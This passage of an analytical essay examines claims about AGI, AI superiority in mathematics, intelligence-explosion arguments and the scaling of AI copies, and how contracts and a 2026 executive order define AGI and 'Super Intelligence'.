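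Levy sees that this doesn't make people safe from competition. People outcompete birds without being able to fly, and an AI might likewise succeed by other means. It could also read what human cultures have written down and develop a culture of its own. Levy expects such AIs to have a reason to keep people flourishing, because groups reason better when their members disagree, and people would bring different views. This step is the weakest, because a company that wanted different views could train several models on different data, and Levy grants that AIs might simulate the diversity they need.

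### Chalmers's version without "intelligence"

Chalmers first restates Good's argument in terms of AI+, an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, an AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ creates a more intelligent system, which creates another, until one of them is an AI++. The crucial assumption is the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

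How far intelligence rises depends on the size of the increase in each generation. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the increases never stop, but their combined effect is only about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, yet he expects a 10% increase to lead to more than 10% in the next generation. One reason he gives is that Alan Turing was not vastly more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This comparison overlooks the many other people who developed the computer. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the growth assumptions behind arguments like this one, including Chalmers's, as implausible.

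Some people deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on one scale. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that does without it and has three premises:

1. There is a capacity $G$ such that an increase in $G$ brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with $G$.
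2. We can create systems with more $G$ than we have.
3. A large enough increase in $G$ always produces some increase in another capacity, $H$, that we care about.

$G$ might be programming ability and $H$ some kind of scientific reasoning. If the premises are true, both capacities will explode unless something stops the process, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is active prevention or a lack of motivation.

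This is an improvement because it turns a vague question about intelligence into narrower ones that researchers can test. They could measure whether models that program better also build better programmers, and whether those models also improve at chemistry. Chalmers accepts that how far such capacities increase together is an open question. For example, programming ability might explode without much gain in wisdom.

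But the new version still depends on whether "we" means individuals or groups. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees creates an AI that programs better than any of them. The AI has more $G$ than each employee but perhaps less than the company. If "we" means the company as the AI's creator but an individual in the comparison with the AI, premise 2 is true but doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion. If "we" means the company both times, the argument works, but the first AI in the series has to surpass the company. The first version has the same problem. Chalmers defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent human, then assumes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, which may be an organisation.

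### An explosion among many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers on a team at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that any intelligence explosion will be social, and that it was a mistake to imagine a single mind improving itself. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

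Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the pattern. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each a different part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can do the same. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 conduct something like a debate as they reason, with different perspectives questioning and checking one another. The models developed this behavior when developers rewarded them for correct answers, though nobody trained them to do it, and the researchers found that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

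If they are right, the proper comparison for an intelligence explosion is with a group, not with Good's "any man". But the evidence about debates supports them less than it seems to, because a debate inside one model shows that a single system can get some of the benefits of a group. That makes the single mind they reject somewhat more plausible. The historical pattern may not carry over to AI either, because it comes from people, who can't copy their memories into one another.

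A social explosion would not necessarily include people, either. Evans and colleagues expect billions of humans to work with trillions of agents and say that humans "remain in the loop". But a society of agents that copy themselves and recombine their results would be just as social without humans. Whether people stay involved depends on what they can still contribute and on who makes the rules.

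### From one copy to an organisation

The best reason to infer group-level capability from expert performance on tasks is that an AI can be copied. If one copy can do an expert's work, a thousand copies may do the work of a thousand experts. If the AI is an expert in every role an organisation needs, including management, copies of it could fill all the roles, and success at tasks would then lead to group-level capability.

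How far this works depends on what each extra copy adds. Let one expert's output be 1, and let $c$ be the output of one copy. A simple rule for the output of $N$ copies is

$$Y(N) = c\,N^a$$

where $a = 1$ means that copies lose nothing by working together, and a lower $a$ means that they duplicate work, wait for each other or run out of useful things to do. The table takes $c = 1$, so that one copy equals one expert.

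| Copies | Output if $a = 1$ | Output if $a = 0.75$ | Output if $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 |

With $a = 0.5$, output grows as the square root of the number of copies, so a million copies produce 1,000 times as much as one expert. The value 0.5 is only an assumption, and the true value surely varies between kinds of work.

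Diminishing returns apply to people as well as to the copies, because people in large organisations also duplicate work and wait for each other. If the square root applied to people too, a million people would match a million copies. The copies fall behind only if they combine less well than people do. Suppose $a$ is 0.75 for people, because they bring different training and ideas, and 0.5 for the copies. Then 10,000 people produce 1,000 times as much as one expert, and it takes a million copies to equal them. If each copy does twice as much as an expert, 250,000 are enough.

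Shared mistakes reduce the total further. If a tenth of a project depends on something that every copy gets wrong, a million copies produce at most 900 times as much as one expert instead of 1,000. If the rest of the project relies on that tenth, they may produce nothing useful. For pooled judgements there is a standard formula. When $N$ equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

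$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million copies are about as good as 100 independent ones, and no number of further copies would take them past 100. If their errors are identical, a million copies are no better than one. An owner can reduce the problem by using different models or by checking results against experiments, though both cost money.

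Testers can measure $a$ by giving the same project to one copy, then 10, 100 and 1,000. If 100 copies produce ten times as much as one, $a$ is 0.5 over that range. Extending the result from a thousand copies to a million would still be a guess, since the larger group might run out of chips, laboratory space or good problems.

Copying can also repair Good's third line. One would say that as many copies of the machine as its owner can run are better at designing AI than the organisation that built it, rather than that the machine surpasses any man. If that is true, the copies can design something better than themselves. It still doesn't follow that the improvements will continue for long.

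### What each conclusion needs

Better performance than humans on tasks strongly supports a claim about jobs if the tests cover the whole job, including the unexpected problems that come up. A claim about research is different because a research field is a group of people. An AI that does each researcher's tasks better might automate a laboratory if it can also run the laboratory as a whole, but results on separate tasks don't show that it can.

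The conclusion that AI will outcompete humanity requires the greatest superiority. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this advantage to the society around him. AI Impacts therefore treats individual human intelligence as the wrong bar for outcompeting humans. But Grace's best guess is that AI will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, so the advantage people get from society may not protect them much.

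Other obstacles might limit an AI's power. That power would depend partly on what people let the AI own and do, and its owners might keep whatever it earned. People would also have AI tools of their own, which would narrow the gap between them and the AI. The table shows what these conclusions require.

| Conclusion | Reading it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI will replace people in a job | Task-level superiority over the people who do that job, plus enough general problem-solving to handle surprises | AI is cheap enough, and employers and the law allow it |
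| AI will take over work it wasn't prepared for | General problem-solving over the range of that work | It can learn from the practice and information available there |
| AI will automate research in a field | Group-level capability compared with that field, including on unfamiliar problems | It can get experiments done and check the results |
| AI will cause an intelligence explosion | Group-level capability at designing AI, compared with the organisation that built it | Each improvement leads to another large enough, and chips and energy keep up |
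| AI will outcompete humanity | Group-level capability compared with humanity and its AI tools | AI can achieve goals in the world, has the resources to do so, and acts against human interests or without human control |

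## Four claims judged step by step

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but that users could decide for themselves. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

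Huang filled in two of the six blanks by naming Astra as the system and September 2026 as the date. Brockman didn't settle on one system. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before Astra's launch, he thought the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, found that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

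The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman did use a definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That definition would clarify very little. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responds to the phrase by asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and also under what conditions and with what tools.

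Huang had already said in March that AGI had arrived, when the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Barrientos reports in *The Billion-Dollar Asterisk* that Huang also said 100,000 AI agents couldn't build Nvidia. According to TechSpot, Huang pointed to the popularity of AI agents as evidence in March and to Astra in September. AGI can't have arrived in both months unless the meaning of the word had changed.

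OpenAI's leaders disagreed as well. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Astra, Sam Altman said about a week before the launch that the company wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there. Huxiu concludes that AGI can't have arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, because people with different definitions would go on disagreeing however capable the system was.

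To get a verdict, someone has to choose a definition. The table applies four to Astra.

| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and the evidence is mostly against it |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Unknown, because the project's published scores stop at GPT-5 |
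| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Shown for one set of games, but not for human skills in general |
| Fridman's definition | Starting, growing and running a successful technology company | Not shown |

AGI Society used a much longer list of tests, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test, and observed that researchers accept none of them as the definitive test for AGI. For some of these tests, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, so it can't count towards a claim about Astra alone.

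Aguilera Briones tested an earlier claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The results help explain why such announcements persuade people. Aguilera Briones also graded each family of definitions on whether it could settle a public dispute. The claim held only under the performance family, which got the lowest mark on four of the five criteria: breadth, clarity about autonomy, clarity about which humans, and stability over time. The claim failed under the two families that got the best marks, psychological test batteries and efficiency of learning.

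The marks are one person's judgement, but the diagnosis is convincing. The claim compares AI with a well-educated adult, a standard taken from a definition that requires competence across the board, but then applies a rule that only requires outperforming humans at many tasks. A defender can reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, since an employer may not care whether a system has a human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this is a reasonable argument for choosing the easier definition. But anyone who makes it has to say openly that they are using the easier definition, and can't also claim to have met the harder one.

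Critics can also choose a definition of AGI that suits their conclusion. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this refutes the claim that Astra is AGI only if AGI has to match people at everything. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that independent critics keep raising the standard. Its example is Gary Marcus, who now uses ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester says that Astra meets the consultancy's own definition of AGI.

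Since OpenAI built the model, its charter is a fair standard. A completed claim could be:

> By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, working without step-by-step help, did tasks that account for more than half of all wages better than the people now employed to do them.

The available evidence is against this claim. Much paid work is physical, and on freelance projects that need only a computer, Astra matched paid professionals about a fifth of the time. Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra. The verdict would change if outsiders picked whole jobs at random, weighted them by wages and found that Astra beat professionals on more than half. Ben, who cares about new situations, could already accept the narrower claim that Astra learns small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person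 who finishes them.

Huang's endorsement adds almost nothing to this evidence because he isn't an independent judge, though that doesn't make him wrong. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. Huang's post was a reply to the head of the company that built the data centre, and it mentioned that another 400,000 chips were on the way.

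### "AI surpasses humans at mathematics"

This claim has much better evidence. According to Huxiu, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one dating from 1999, and published 249 pages of manuscripts with proofs that a computer can check step by step. The checking matters because a similar earlier claim was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but the mathematician who keeps the list pointed out that it had only found solutions in existing papers.

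The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. In November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One was to find an efficient method for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest diet with enough vitamins. AI was also used that month to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

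A list of famous open problems includes only problems that nobody has solved, so humans start at 0% and a single success puts AI ahead. The selection rule for ARC-AGI-3 had the opposite effect, because it guaranteed that humans would "solve 100%".

Announcements also leave out the failures. Suppose mathematicians and an AI each spend a year on the same 1,000 open problems. The mathematicians solve 30 and the AI solves 20, including five that the mathematicians also solve. The AI's owner can announce the 15 problems that only the AI solved, even though the mathematicians solved more overall.

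This weakens any claim about rates of success, but it doesn't make the individual results less impressive. Many of the best mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis over more than 160 years. No individual has ever solved such important problems in so many fields within one year. With the blanks filled in, this claim is true:

> In 2026 the best AI systems, with as much computing as their owners chose to buy, solved more major open problems than any individual mathematician did.

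"The best AI systems" refers to several models from more than one stage of development, and people chose the problems. The claim therefore doesn't establish that a single model, working on its own, is a better mathematician than anyone alive.

A more basic objection is that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, made this argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they think AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark.

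Proving hard theorems used to be a good proxy for mathematical understanding. A person who proves one nearly always knows why it is true, can explain it to others and has some idea of what else the method could do. But these abilities are correlated in people, as arithmetic and vocabulary are, and the correlation may not hold for machines. An AI could produce a correct 500-page proof that teaches its readers almost nothing.

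Whether AI could surpass humans at understanding depends on whose understanding counts. If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, AI can help or hinder them but can't surpass them, because only their understanding counts. If the AI's own understanding counts, testers could look for it by removing one of a theorem's assumptions and asking which parts of the proof still hold, or by asking the AI to use the same idea on a different problem.

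The medallists' argument limits the claim, but the solutions still matter. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening. A company that schedules aircraft can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works.

So AI has surpassed every individual at solving major, clearly stated problems, but it is too early to say the same of mathematics as a whole. Better evidence on problem-solving would come from choosing a list of problems in advance and reporting every failure. To test the rest of mathematics, specialists could ask mathematicians and AI systems to propose new definitions and conjectures in a young field, hide who wrote which, and see after five years which ones other people had found worth using.

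### "AI will be smarter than all humans combined"

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and "smarter than all humans combined" by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he moved the 2029 date to 2030 or 2031.

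Kurzweil's version is the easier one to check, because he explained the arithmetic. He took a human brain to perform about $10^{16}$ calculations per second and rounded the number of people up to $10^{10}$, so all human brains together perform

$$10^{16} \times 10^{10} = 10^{26}$$

calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on it. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, which is where the billion comes from.

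This fills in most of the blanks, but it measures computing capacity, not what the computing is used for. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each performs about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ calculations per second, 100,000 of them have the capacity of about 25,000 brains. Matching all of humanity would take 400,000 such clusters, or 40 billion chips, which is about five for every person on Earth. By Kurzweil's measure, then, AI is nowhere near all humans combined, even though it has already proved theorems that no human had managed to prove.

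Musk gave no measure of intelligence. In both of his forecasts, AI takes about four years to go from surpassing one person to surpassing everyone combined, and the growth rate this requires depends on what "combined" means. If the intelligence of 8 billion people simply adds up, AI's intelligence has to double about 33 times in four years, or once every six weeks. If combined intelligence grows only with the square root of the number of people, because they duplicate each other's work, everyone together equals about 89,000 individuals. That takes 16 or 17 doublings, or one about every three months. If "combined" means the best person at each task, the number of people doesn't matter.

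| Meaning of "all humans combined" | How to check it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The computing capacity of all brains | Count chips and agree on a figure for the brain | AI is far behind on Kurzweil's figures |
| The best person at each task | Test AI against the world's best on a fixed list | AI is ahead at chess and on some famous open problems, but behind at many other tasks |
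| A research field working for ten years on one problem | Use the Google DeepMind standard for ASI | Nobody has run the comparison |
| Everything people achieve in a year | Compare total output with and without AI | AI is far behind, since people still do most of the world's work |

As in any comparison with a group, the claim also has to specify that the people can't use the AI they are being compared with. Otherwise, they could always do at least as well as the AI by using it.

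As Musk worded it, then, the forecast can't turn out either true or false. This version can:

> By the end of 2031, AI systems on the market will beat the best results that people have achieved without AI on at least 90 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a public list of the world's work.

The claim isn't true today, because even the best agent falls short of paid professionals on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether it will be true in 2031 is an open question that people could bet on. Rapid gains on whole projects or robots that could do skilled manual work would make it more likely. It would be less likely if AI kept improving only at problems with checkable answers. Anyone who wants to run the test should start collecting the human results now, before it becomes hard to find experts who work without AI.

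### Definitions with legal force

A vague word matters more in a contract than in a speech, because a contract can move billions of dollars. Huxiu traces the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft through four versions. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI, but the contract never made clear what AGI was. The aim was to stop any one company from owning something so important.

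| Version | What would limit Microsoft's rights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as a second trigger | A system can generate profits of roughly $100 billion | Whoever estimates the profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and independent experts confirm it | The expert panel |
| April 2026 | The licence runs to 2032 and the sharing of revenue to 2030 | Nobody has to |

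Aguilera Briones proposes asking five questions about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. The 2019 clause does badly on these questions because OpenAI's board would have certified a milestone that freed its own company from Microsoft's claims, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute the declaration.

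The profit trigger replaced a dispute about intelligence with one about money, which is easier to settle. But profit is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system could earn $100 billion by designing one very successful drug, while a general system might earn little if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply.

The panel solved the problem of self-certification, but AGI still had no definition. Anyone can apply the fixed dates without one. However, the dates are unrelated to AGI, so this part of the deal no longer serves the original aim of keeping AGI out of one company's hands.

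The change also affects how much weight to give Brockman's announcement. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have started an expert review and put Microsoft's rights in question, but by September it had no contractual effect. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the timing, which seems right, but people usually take more care over statements that have consequences.

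On 29 September 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. In federal use, the term therefore covers all AI, including a program that sorts an agency's post, and is unrelated to Bostrom's superintelligence or to ASI.

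Under this usage, "the government uses Super Intelligence" is true and easy to check, but it isn't evidence of how AI compares with people. The president set the term, and every AI system qualifies, so nobody has to certify one. It is less clear who gains, but a company that sells an ordinary AI product to a federal agency can probably advertise, truthfully, that the agency bought its "Super Intelligence." Readers of news from Washington now have to check whether "super intelligence" means a system far beyond human ability or an ordinary one such as a chatbot.

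The order also shows why it isn't enough to take definitions away from companies. Aguilera Briones wants countries to be able to contest the definitions they import from foreign laboratories, but warns that letting a ministry or a national champion define the term only changes who controls it. A good legal definition depends on its purpose. A definition that decides ownership should be exact because both sides will look for loopholes, whereas one that triggers safety checks can be broad, since testing a harmless system does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. A single legal definition of AGI would probably serve at least one of these purposes badly.

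### Whether to drop the word

Johnson's questions, the contract and the order all suggest that people should simply name the capability they mean instead of saying "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of colleagues argue for something similar in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, in which people wrongly believe they are working towards the same goal. It also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, since a "general" system is supposedly for everything. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several different ones and give more people a say in choosing them.

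In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was a milestone because everyone could see that it had happened and its effects were immediate. They expect no such moment for AI, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, however capable it is. They argue that firms and governments would have no reason to act differently the day after a company announced AGI.

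This argument depends on their view that AI will spread slowly. If AI that could do all of a laboratory's research led to much better AI within months, crossing that line would matter a great deal. But the line would be the automation of AI research, which people can name and measure without mentioning AGI.

There are also good reasons to keep a common term. Aguilera Briones points out that a word used only to help people talk to each other can be vaguer than one that has to settle disputes. Without a common term, forecasters who have asked about AGI for years could no longer compare old answers with new ones, imperfect as the comparison is. People who list capabilities separately can also miss that one system has them all. Separate models for drafting contracts, writing software and planning experiments would each affect a different profession, but a single cheap system that did all three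 could affect most offices at once, and people need a word for such a system.

New terms don't stay clear for long, either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids "AGI" because it sounds too much like science fiction, according to Huxiu. He says "powerful AI" instead, but that doesn't specify how powerful. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" has much the same gaps as the term it was meant to replace. If careful writers gave up "AGI", the people still using it would mostly be those with something to sell. Altman himself has called "AGI" an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

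The best compromise is to use "AGI" as a loose name for a subject, as people use "health", and to leave it out of anything that a decision depends on. A contract, law, bet or purchase agreement should specify the system, the people it is compared with, the tasks and the conditions.

Brockman's announcement of the AGI era at Astra's launch changed nobody's obligations. OpenAI had also decided that the model reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That finding led the company to delay the release for more safety tests and limit the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold was useful because it named a capability that testers could look for. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond, so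 it remains unclear who should certify that a model has such a capability.
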